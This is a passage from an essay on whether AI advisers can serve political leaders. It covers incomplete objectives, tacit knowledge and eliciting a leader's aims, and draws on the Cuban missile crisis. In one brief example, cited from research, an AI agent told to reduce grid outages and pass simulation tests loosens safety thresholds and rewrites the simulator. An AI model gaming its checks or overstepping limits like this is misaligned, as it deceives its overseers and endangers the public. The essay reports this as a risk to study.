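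Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* that those conditions are a poor guide to when a reversal will happen. They require that things can get worse without limit, but the leader in the illustration suffers a reversal even though the value can't fall below zero. Neth proposes a better test. A reversal will eventually happen if the principal starts with some of an unstated good, and losing all of it would leave the principal worse off than at the start, whatever else improved. The illustration meets this test because a leader with no allies can get a value of at most 2.83.

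The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point. If the leader had begun with only 1 unit of concessions and 1 of trust, for a value of 2.00, the strong adviser's one-sided plan would have been an improvement. Reversal is mainly a danger for leaders who have a lot to lose. A government that is losing a war might gain even from an adviser that ignores half of what it cares about.

The machines in these proofs act on the world themselves, whereas a leader can read an adviser's plan to sacrifice every ally and reject it. With an adviser, a reversal can happen only if the leader misses the cost, accepts the recommendation without enough checking, or delegates the decision.

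### How much would a leader have to say?

If incomplete objectives are dangerous, a leader could try to give more complete ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information that would take for a very capable agent that pursues one fixed objective. In simplified notation, their result is:

bits of information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is how much better an acceptable result is than what the agent would get by pursuing a goal unrelated to the principal's.

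Suppose, as an invented example, that the best possible result scores 1, an acceptable one scores 0.5, and pursuing an unrelated goal scores about 0.01. D is then about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the principal must supply at least 2.3 million bits. If p is one half, the principal must supply at least about 5 bits, the content of five yes-or-no answers. The formula gives only a minimum, so five answers might still not be enough.

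Marklund and colleagues describe a case much closer to the first, and far larger. In their example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens to the software. Any particular record is almost impossible to bring about, so the principal would need to specify a huge number of acceptable records. An agent told to reduce outages and pass simulation tests might loosen the safety thresholds and rewrite the simulator.

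A head of government is in a better position than the agent in the main proof. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, but a president who would hate a nuclear war over Cuba would hate one over Berlin too. Marklund and colleagues reply that an agent would still need too much information even if it could treat similar outcomes alike, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The outcomes in which the missiles leave Cuba form one such group, and a government could pursue them by threat, by trade or by force. When one of these fails, another may work.

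Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the principal can give, some objective and some limited level of capability will let the agent do better than the best policy chosen with no information. The weak adviser in the reversal illustration is an example.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who compare an agent's rating of every possible state of the world with people's ratings. If people consider no state perfect, an agent can disagree with them about a single state and still steer towards the worst one. In the paper's example, a railway junction has four possible settings, and the agent rates three as people do but rates the one that causes a collision as the best.

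The more outcomes people would consider perfect, the more disagreement they can tolerate from an agent. If 20 of 100 states are perfect, an agent has to disagree with them about at least 21 states before it can be catastrophic in this sense. A leader who would be fully satisfied with many different settlements can therefore be less precise about their objectives than one who wants a particular treaty.

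This proof shows that disastrous misstatements are possible, but not how often leaders would make them. No president would mistakenly rate a collision as the best outcome. Forgetting to mention the allies is much more likely, so the square-root illustration is a better guide than the railway example.

Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always choosing the very best. A leader's staff could do something similar by asking for several good plans and choosing among them.

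### Advice that needs few stated aims

Much of an adviser's work doesn't involve pursuing an objective. Kennedy's advisers wanted different outcomes in October 1962, but all of them needed to know how soon the missiles in Cuba could be launched. Forecasts and feasibility checks are useful to leaders with very different aims, and even to a leader who is confused about their own aims.

Forecasts and checks add the same amount of value whatever the angle. If they are worth 4, and a recommendation is worth 5 out of a possible 10, the leader gets 9 out of 14, or 64% of the possible value instead of half. The multiplier still applies to recommendations, but it doesn't set a ceiling on advice in general, because better forecasts can help a leader whose stated aims never improve.

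The objection also has a limit, because somebody must decide what to forecast. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat choosing which predictions to make as part of the human's contribution. Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, and got an answer only to that question. An AI adviser can reduce this problem by forecasting many consequences nobody asked about and letting the leader ignore most of them. That would also make a reversal less likely, because a leader who reads that the plan will lose the country every ally can object.

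Different aims also tend to require the same early steps. Keeping Cuba under surveillance, keeping the discovery secret for a few days and getting forces ready suited nearly everyone in Kennedy's group. An adviser who knew only roughly what Kennedy wanted could have recommended all three. The angle between the stated and actual aims is therefore often small at the start of a crisis and widens when the leader has to choose between, say, an air strike and a blockade. The multiplier and the ceiling still apply, but they do the leader little harm until that point.

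Shared steps can start to work against the leader's objective, however, if the adviser treats them as goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple model of how this happens. Suppose reaching the real goal earns an agent 100 points, followed by a very long stretch with almost none, and someone has mistakenly attached 5 points to each turn spent at an intermediate step. If the whole trip to the goal takes more than 20 turns, it averages less than 5 points a turn, so an agent maximising its average score will stay at the intermediate step for ever. Similarly, if a leader praised sanctions as useful leverage, the adviser could recommend keeping them, adding more and never trading them for a settlement.

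Premise 2 is also too strong. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people and governments want, so they can fill in some of what a leader leaves out. Models differ a lot in whether they do. In Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 was far more reluctant to launch than GPT-5.2.

This weakens all three versions of the argument, because the adviser's understanding of the leader's aim can be more accurate than the leader's own statement of it. But the model is guessing what a typical leader wants. It could reasonably assume that Kennedy wanted to avoid killing civilians, but it would have found it much harder to guess that he would give up the missiles in Turkey. Experiments on eliciting people's preferences can show how much better a model does when it asks. At the extreme, an adviser that supplied all the aims itself would be Machiavelli's shrewd man.

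### Aims that form during the discussion

So far we have assumed that the leader has a fixed aim and only describes it badly. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, doubted that policymakers have such aims. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. They learn how much they value one thing relative to another when a real choice forces them to trade some of one for more of the other. They therefore choose aims and policies together, usually by comparing a few options that differ only slightly from current policy, and correct their mistakes in the next round.

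Kennedy's week fits this description fairly well. It took days of argument before he said he could accept the bombers but not the missiles. If someone had asked him on the first morning to list all his objectives, he might not have included that distinction.

If Lindblom is right, premise 4 is false, because an adviser who offers better options also helps the leader form better objectives. Suppose the staff's advice is worth 5, with R = 10 and an angle of 60 degrees. A better adviser raises R to 12, and its options also help the leader narrow the angle to 45 degrees. The advice is now worth 8.5, whereas it would have been worth only 6 if the angle had stayed the same. The multiplier still applies, but the share lost changes as the adviser improves, so good advice can raise the ceiling.

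Lindblom's method of small steps is also a good defence against reversal. In the square-root illustration, a leader who checked the results after each unit of concessions would see things improve up to 4 and get worse at 5, and would then tell the adviser to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular corrections like this can guarantee improvement if the principal names whatever he or she currently cares about most, the machine does not waste resources, and the world does not change too much between corrections. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that agents should keep learning what the principal wants as they work.

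Neth thinks a principal who could meet these conditions would hardly need a simplified objective, since the conditions require knowing how much every attribute matters at every point. He suggests a less demanding rule of stopping when things start to get worse and trying a new objective. This won't find the best outcome, but the leader only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse.

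War often doesn't allow even that. An air strike on Cuba would have been one large step that Kennedy couldn't have taken back if he regretted it. Lindblom's objection therefore doesn't remove the danger of reversal for decisions that are big, fast and irreversible, which include many of those on which leaders most want advice. The blockade was closer to Lindblom's method, because it gave Kennedy time to see the Soviet response while he kept the strike in preparation.

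An adviser that helps to form a leader's aims can also push those aims in the wrong direction. If Lindblom's objection is right, better advice is more valuable than the original argument implies, but the adviser has more influence too.

### Whose objectives?

The argument also depends on there being a single principal. Graham Allison used the missile crisis in *Essence of Decision* (1971) to argue that a government's decision often results from bargaining among officials who want different things. Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described leaders as negotiating simultaneously with the foreign government and with the people at home who have to accept the deal. If they are right, a government may have no aim for anyone to state.

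Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that AI can ease some limits on a decision without settling which objectives to pursue. He wants organisations to ask whose objectives an AI-assisted evaluation uses and who can challenge them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the problem to get worse because AI brings more agencies and allies into contact, each with its own values and priorities.

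The multiplier still applies when an adviser serves one person. In October 1962 that person was Kennedy, and advice could fit his aims better or worse regardless of what Taylor and Stevenson wanted. For a government as a whole, the angle may have no meaning, because there is no single direction to measure it from.

The ceiling becomes more important. If parliament, the army or an ally can block a settlement, their consent is one of the limits on R. But an AI adviser can help without anyone stating complete objectives, because people can support the same policy for different reasons. McNamara and Taylor, for example, had first raised a blockade with different plans in mind. Lindblom thought that agreement on a policy was often the only practical test of whether it was good. An adviser that searched for policies people could support for different reasons could be very useful to a divided cabinet.

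Reversal can also happen in politics. Neth compares the attributes in these models to people bargaining over a fixed budget, with an unstated attribute being someone excluded from the bargaining. An adviser that serves only the president's stated aim might recommend a plan that gives the foreign ministry or a junior ally nothing. A coalition is slower than a lone leader but also safer, because those groups can object before the plan goes ahead. They lose that chance if the president consults a chatbot in private.

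A busy leader's objectives would often reach an AI adviser through an aide who writes the prompt. Hill describes how assumptions, doubts and dissent can disappear as analysis passes from analysts up to the executive who approves it, even if everyone does their job well. The same could happen to objectives on their way down. An aide could easily shorten "Remove the missiles, but I can live with the bombers" to "remove the offensive weapons", and a capable adviser would then plan to destroy the bombers too.

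Leaders may also choose to be vague. If an aim is precise, coalition members can see what they are going to lose, and the aim can leak to the other side. Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, and he could hardly have listed that among his objectives in a widely shared memorandum. A leader who knows exactly what he or she wants can therefore still give an adviser a poor statement of aims. A leader might confide more easily in a machine than in a cabinet, but probably not if every prompt is a presidential record, as the House Democrats told Trump.

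## What do leaders and diplomats know that they cannot put into words?

Experienced leaders and diplomats know a great deal about particular people, institutions and situations, and they never write much of it down. An adviser would lack this knowledge even if a leader stated every aim perfectly. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, disagreed and thought Khrushchev might settle if he could say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Thompson could state that conclusion, but he probably couldn't have listed everything about Khrushchev that led him to it.

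An AI adviser would have needed to hear Thompson's conclusion or reach it some other way. Whether it could have done so without being told depends on why the knowledge is unspoken.

### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, or while believing a wrong explanation. People can also read moods in a face but name the signs only vaguely. Polanyi gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice named Gold from photographs, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

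Polanyi explains this by how attention works. A person attends to the whole, such as a face, and relies on the details without attending to them. Focusing on the details can ruin the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. An ambassador who tried to note every sign that a minister was bluffing might get worse at recognizing a bluff.

He also cites experiments in which researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which ones, they named the wrong ones. An expert's explanation of a judgment can therefore be sincere but wrong. If an aide had interviewed Thompson to build an AI system's files on Khrushchev, some of the reasons he gave might not have been the ones that had persuaded him.

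Polanyi thought the details could be uncovered. Studies of movement can identify some of what a skilled person does, and the people in the shock experiments could easily see the right syllables once they knew which ones they were. His claim is about what people can tell of their own knowledge, and it leaves open what an observer, or a machine with enough examples, could find out.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

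The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken simply because people keep secrets or don't realise what someone else needs to know. Collins first studied this among scientists building a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain that people who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed because the wire from it was too long. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its way of mounting the component upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short whether or not they knew why that mattered.

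Leaders and diplomats leave some things unsaid that they could put into words. An embassy might know that a foreign minister's deputy really decides trade policy, but never report it because everyone in the building already knows. Kennedy kept his willingness to give up the missiles in Turkey secret from most of his government. An AI adviser can learn such things as soon as someone tells it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. At a summit, an interpreter can speak one sentence while listening to the next, and may not be able to explain how. Collins thinks science could explain such abilities in principle. These abilities matter least for an AI adviser, because a machine can often do the same job in a different way, as translation software does.

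Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to suit the occasion. Someone who greeted everyone identically could seem hostile or mad. Much of diplomacy resembles greeting. A two-week delay in answering a letter may be an insult from one government and normal from another, and either meaning could change after an election, so a written guide would soon go out of date. Collins believes nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius might manage it.

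The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and Collins points out that they feel alike to anyone who lacks them. A diplomat who says "you had to be there" may be describing knowledge that is hard to put into words, or knowledge that nobody bothered to write down.

Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot access most collective knowledge because experts pass it on in conversation. In their main example, Collins sent a group of physicists a paper attacking the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. One of them praised its writing and equations, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style seemed wrong. They had learned to make such judgments largely by talking to each other, in a small group that no language model could join. A president's inner circle is also a small, closed group whose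 members talk to each other a lot.

Collins and Thorne go further and say that models improve because people write more or correct the models by hand, not because the models reason better. That is hard to reconcile with AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, since nobody had written down the answer. But their point about access still holds, because better reasoning can't recover everything people said in an unrecorded meeting.

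Whether models have tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, roughly an internal structure that explains a pattern of correct answers without containing an explicit statement of the rule behind them. This is compatible with Collins and Thorne's point about access, because a model could absorb the unwritten rules of a community that writes a lot, such as newspaper columnists, and still miss those of a cabinet that settles everything by talking.

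### Berlin's sense of what fits

In a BBC talk, *Political judgement* (1957), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described political skill as mainly the ability to understand a situation and guess what will work in it, which is different from deciding how much each result matters. In the printed version, Berlin (1996) asks what Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany, knew that Emperor Joseph II of Austria did not. Joseph was probably cleverer and better read, but he failed to achieve his aims. Berlin's answer is that Bismarck could combine countless small, changing facts into a single picture, with an acute sense of "what fits with what". He understood how Germans, Frenchmen and Russians might react, much as a sculptor understands clay.

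Berlin doubted that a science of politics could replace this gift. Suppose a statesman in a crisis asks a team of political scientists to collect similar cases from history and extract laws from them. They would find only a few cases. Once they had removed everything peculiar to each one, what remained would be too general to help, and the peculiarities may matter most. Hörcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, traces this view to Berlin's beliefs that people are free and that nations have different political cultures.

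The KGB's RYAN model, which produced a single score, is a good example of what Berlin feared. A language model fits that description less clearly, because it doesn't work by applying laws of history and can take in many particulars about one situation. Berlin compared the political gift to that of novelists such as Tolstoy, whose books language models are trained on. But he also thought this gift required something like direct acquaintance, the way parents know their children, and a model that works from documents has only other people's descriptions.

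Language models also have a weakness that is almost the opposite of Bismarck's gift. Collins and Thorne call it overshadowing: a familiar answer is so dominant that a model gives it even after a small change to the question has made it nonsense. They invented a new variation on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, and the models' answers differed starkly from people's. They expect models to catch up on this version, as models did on an earlier one. An AI adviser could make the same kind of mistake by treating a new blockade as a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis and overlooking the fact that makes it different.

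People also compare current crises to past ones. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*, Payne recalls that Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, while the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, compared anything less than an attack to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Berlin's account has a serious gap because it offers no way to recognise good judgment before the results are known. He picked Bismarck because Bismarck succeeded. He remarks that people of good judgment seem to have more luck than others, but a simpler explanation is that historians credit lucky leaders with good judgment.

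Berlin also leaves room for better methods. He repeats a story, which he says may not be true, that Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, was asked what principle he used to decide whether to go to war. Salisbury replied that he decided whether to take an umbrella by looking at the sky. Berlin concedes that this approach would be too subjective if there were a reliable science of political weather-forecasting. Something like that science now exists, but only for short-term questions with clear answers.

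### When to trust an expert's intuition

Psychologists have found both very good and very poor intuition among experts. Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, describe the two main lines of research. Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters, who usually do well. They quickly match a fire to ones they remember, then check whether the first plan that comes to mind would work. Paul Meehl found that simple statistical formulas predicted at least as accurately as psychologists and other professionals.

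Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to reconcile these results. They concluded that intuition is reliable when the environment is predictable enough to have patterns and the expert has had enough practice and clear feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Gerras and Hill argue that war almost never meets these conditions. Leaders fight few wars, the results can take years to appear, and nobody finds out what a different decision would have led to. Summits are only a little better, because the other side hides its reactions.

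Political experts have forecast about as poorly as these conditions would lead us to expect. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock borrowed from another of Berlin's essays the distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. The foxes did better, which supports Berlin's distrust of grand theories, but they did not beat the best statistical rules.

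National security officials also tend to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 estimates by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved the results, so some of this overconfidence is easy to correct.

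These studies tested forecasts about the world in general, not what an ambassador knows about a minister she has met fifty times. She makes small predictions about him every week, such as whether he will keep a promise to call back, and soon learns whether she was right. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, her intuition about him may be quite good. A president deciding whether to attack has had no such practice. The most reliable tacit knowledge in a government therefore probably belongs to people who deal with the same foreigners constantly, and concerns how those foreigners behave in ordinary business.

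Even this knowledge has limits in a crisis, which differs from ordinary business. Thompson was right that Khrushchev would settle, and that a promise not to invade Cuba would matter to him. But the settlement also included removing the American missiles from Turkey, a trade Thompson had argued against.

Gerras and Hill conclude that the military should not assume human intuition is inherently better than AI. This is fair, but an AI system, like a person, can't learn from feedback that doesn't exist. They reply that a machine can survive its mistakes more easily than a soldier can. That helps only if the machine can make many mistakes, which would require simulated wars, and the lessons would be only as good as the simulation.

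### Measuring what written criteria miss

Nobody has measured how much of what diplomats know cannot be put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), measures something similar in seven other fields: mathematics, code, law, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. It covers 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts. The judgments are decisions people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which patents examiners granted and which jokes readers voted for.

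The researchers trained two models to predict these decisions. The first model used only each text's scores on written criteria, such as whether a programmer's message explains what changed and why. Other language models had proposed these criteria from examples. The second model, which the researchers call the full model, also learned directly from the texts and people's decisions about them. If the criteria captured everything people valued, the full model would predict no better than the first.

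The researchers measured how often each model ranked a text that people had chosen above one they had not. Guessing scores 0.5. On one website where readers vote for short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore:

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

Criteria captured at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks could fall below the figure for their field, as the short stories did. Criteria worked best where experts had picked a few winners and worst where crowds had voted. The gap also tended to grow with the number of judges, though the correlation was moderate (0.46 across 28 tasks). That fits Collins's idea of knowledge that belongs to a group.

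The gap may partly reflect poor criteria, since no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. A good fiction editor might have closed some of it. But the gap remained when Spangher and colleagues kept looking for new criteria until these added almost nothing, and when they tried stronger models as judges. They also corrected for misleading clues, such as a text's length. In the short-story task, this lowered the full model's score from 0.79 towards 0.73, still above what the criteria could reach. They do not claim that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge.

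The study did not cover statecraft. Its law tasks involved patents, public comments on American regulations and answers to legal questions online. The closest task in diplomacy might be predicting which draft of an agreement another government would sign, but it is unclear from the results how large the gap would be. A cabinet's small size suggests a small gap, but peer review had one of the largest gaps, and the researchers suggest this may be because small, insular communities set its standards.

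The most useful result for an AI adviser is that the full model learned things the criteria did not capture. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group other researchers would cite most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. A model may therefore be able to learn from people's decisions what they can't put into words, but it needs many decisions. Most of the tasks had thousands of examples. The smallest, about which comedy sketches a television programme aired, had 144, which is still more than the number of decisions any president has made about blockades.

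### What the records contain

Foreign ministries make thousands of small decisions, such as when a senior diplomat approves, rewrites or rejects a junior's draft. Each of these is an example of the ministry's unwritten standards, and the ministry could train a model on them. The model would learn what the ministry's senior staff accept, which may not be what works abroad.

Old diplomatic cables could be more valuable. They contain decades of claims about foreign leaders, such as that a minister was bluffing or that a president would not survive the winter. Many of the diplomats who wrote them moved to another post before anyone knew whether they were right. An AI system could compare thousands of these claims with what happened next and work out which kinds of judgment had been reliable. This would give diplomats, years later, some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

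Official records of decisions are less trustworthy than transcripts, because people often find their reasons after deciding. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which judges described deciding by hunch and reasoning later, and scientific reviewers used formal criteria to justify an overall impression. A model trained on such records may learn how a government explains its decisions instead of how it makes them. Transcripts include the hesitations and the rejected ideas, but few leaders tape their advisers as Kennedy did. The same records may contain clues to a leader's aims, but claims about those aims are harder to check than a claim about what a foreign minister will do.

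Some of what leaders and diplomats know is never recorded. People rarely write down the tone of a telephone call, or an option that everyone present knew was hopeless. Governments also leave things out on purpose. For years the public record of the Cuban missile crisis omitted Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A model trained on that record would have learned that Khrushchev backed down because of American firmness and a promise not to invade Cuba, which is a dangerous lesson to apply to the next crisis. Recording more conversations would help only up to a point, because diplomats who know that an AI system is recording them will make their frankest remarks elsewhere.

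An AI adviser's advantage is breadth. Thompson knew Khrushchev far better than any archive could have described him, but he could not have read every report from every American embassy. An AI system could read them all, in any language, and would still have them after an ambassador retired. This would help most with relational knowledge. The trade office in one capital may have a fact that the defence office in another needs, without either realising it, and a system that reads both sets of reports could make the connection.

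AI could also build a picture of a foreign leader. In his essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Payne describes asking a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, several months before the invasion. In nine of ten attempts it rated an invasion "likely", meaning a roughly 60 to 79% chance. It based this partly on President Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and it disputed parts of a portrait of him by Fiona Hill, a leading American expert on Russia.

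Payne already knew about the invasion when he chose the question, so this is weak evidence that the model could have given a warning. Putin is also an unusually easy subject, because he had been in power for two decades and people had written an enormous amount about him. A model would have far less material on a general who seized power last week, and a leader would probably learn more from a military attaché who used to have lunch with the general.

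## Can an AI find out what a leader wants?

A leader who can't state an aim may still recognise it on a list, or reveal it by choosing between two possible settlements. An adviser that asks good questions therefore doesn't have to rely on what the leader says unprompted, and this is the main reply to the concern that an AI is limited by the objectives a leader states. Such questions matter only if people state their aims badly without help, and the evidence suggests they do.

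### What people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to imagine that they hadn't yet chosen a business school and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then received a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. On average, the 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them, leaving out 56%. About 71% of the students had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. In a second group of 70, who ranked their objectives a week later, 35% had missed the most important one.

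Another 28 students, who were looking for summer internships, had a week to think about what they wanted and still left out about 53% of their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

Bond and colleagues doubt that the result came from a long list tempting students to tick things they didn't care about. The answers were anonymous, and the students would hardly have rated such things so highly. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A student who forgot to write down "location" would probably still notice that a school was in the wrong city. But an AI adviser with only the student's list might recommend that school, so omissions probably matter more when somebody else makes the recommendation.

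The case closest to a government is Seagate, a disk-drive maker that was merging about a dozen software firms in the mid-1990s. Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each, then let them correct his notes. Together they named 39 objectives for the new company, but the average executive named 14, and only one named more than half. The group agreed that the combined list set out the company's objectives. A head of government could get a fuller list by having several ministers and aides each write one, though they might not agree on the combined list as easily.

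### Telling an AI agent what to do

Even people with a clear aim differ in how well they can explain it to a machine. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Everyone had the same goal, to get as much of the $4,000 as possible, and could run practice negotiations before submitting their instructions.

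In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated with each other directly, and they depended on who had written the agents' instructions. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Because they assigned the goal, their experiment can't show how well people know their own aims, and a leader could have trouble with that as well as with instructing an agent.

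Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then made 186 deals without consulting them. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65 and the weaker one sold it for $38. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

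The two experiments' results may differ because Anthropic built its agents' instructions from interviews with employees instead of having the employees write them. The interviews could have made up for differences in the employees' machine fluency. If so, a leader might do better to let the AI adviser interview them than to write it a memo. But Anthropic didn't test interviews against written instructions, and the employees who volunteered were unusually familiar with AI.

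### Stating preferences or showing them

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared written instructions with past choices as ways to tell an AI what a person wants. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, with real money at stake, and then write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices of a similar kind. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices from their earlier ones, and another predicted them from the prompt.

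| What the model knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices improved on knowing nothing by nine percentage points, and prompts by six. These gains are more informative than the difference between them, which is only three points, though very unlikely to be due to chance.

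Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices, so these preferences can be put into words, but the participants didn't find the right ones. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. An AI adviser could therefore watch a leader choose, write down what the leader seems to want, and ask the leader to correct the description.

Choices gave better predictions than prompts for 46% of people, prompts gave better predictions for 28%, and the rest were tied. The advantage of choices was largest for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more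 complicated and therefore harder to describe. Many leaders may have preferences like this too.

The participants also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. A leader's confidence that a memo conveys the right aims is therefore weak evidence that it does. The leader's staff could check by holding back some past decisions and seeing whether they are easier to predict from the memo or from the remaining decisions.

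### How to ask

Keeney's method identifies objectives before considering options. At Seagate, he first asked each executive about any hopes, desires or plans for the new company. He then asked about the groups it would affect, such as customers and shareholders, and about the executive's personal aims. An interviewer can also ask why each objective matters, to separate ends from means. For example, a president may want sanctions only to force a settlement. Finally, Keeney combined the answers into a diagram showing how some objectives served others.

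Small changes in a request can greatly increase the number of objectives people list. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship and then had a chance to add more. Students asked only to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those first told that people usually miss more than half of their objectives added 2.8, and those also told to find at least nine more added 4.9. The new objectives were about as important as the original ones. An AI adviser could easily use the same prompts with a leader, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make it easier to find out what people want.

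Paired choices can show how much of one aim a leader would give up for another, which a list of aims doesn't. Imagine a prime minister whose country has lost a border province in a war, and who tells her AI adviser that she wants all of it back. The adviser describes two settlements. In the first, she recovers the whole province but two of her five allies leave the alliance. In the second, she recovers half and keeps all five allies. She chooses the second, and says she would still choose it if she recovered only a tenth of the province. When the adviser asks whether she would choose it even if she recovered nothing, she takes longer to answer, then says yes, though she thinks she would probably lose the election.

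The adviser then checks whether she wants the alliance only for protection. It asks her to suppose that nobody will attack her country again, with or without allies, and to choose once more from the first pair. "Still the second," she says. "They came when we asked."

The prime minister's stated aim was territorial, but she ranks alliance unity above it, and not just because allies make her country safer. An adviser that knew only her stated aim would have recommended the first settlement. Asking her to choose between more pairs of settlements could show how far this ranking holds, for example whether she would give up the province to keep one small ally.

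An adviser can also infer a leader's aims from past decisions. It lists the options the leader had each time, estimates what each would have led to, and looks for the weights on those results that best explain their choices. Ellis and Huang did a simple version of this for comparison, using a standard economic formula that describes each person's attitude to risk with one number. The formula predicted 75% of the new choices, about as well as Claude did.

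With a busy leader, the adviser should choose questions that remove as much uncertainty as possible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the leader's aims fully determine which one she gives, and the adviser puts the chance of one answer at p. The expected information from asking, in bits, is:

information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

If the adviser is 90% sure how a leader will answer a question with two possible answers, asking it yields about 0.47 bits of information on average. If the adviser thinks both answers are equally likely, asking yields 1 bit, about twice as much. Ellis and Huang's results fit this. Claude's accuracy rose only from 65% to 68% when it saw a person's answers to two easy questions, which nearly everyone answered the same way. Seeing the answers to two harder questions was enough to match its accuracy with the written prompt.

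The formula doesn't work if the leader is undecided, because the answers may then be as unpredictable as a coin toss and reveal nothing about the leader's aims. The adviser can check for indecision by repeating some questions in different words. It should also skip questions whose answers wouldn't affect its advice. If every realistic settlement keeps the alliance together, the prime minister doesn't need to say what the alliance is worth to her.

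### Why crises are harder than lotteries

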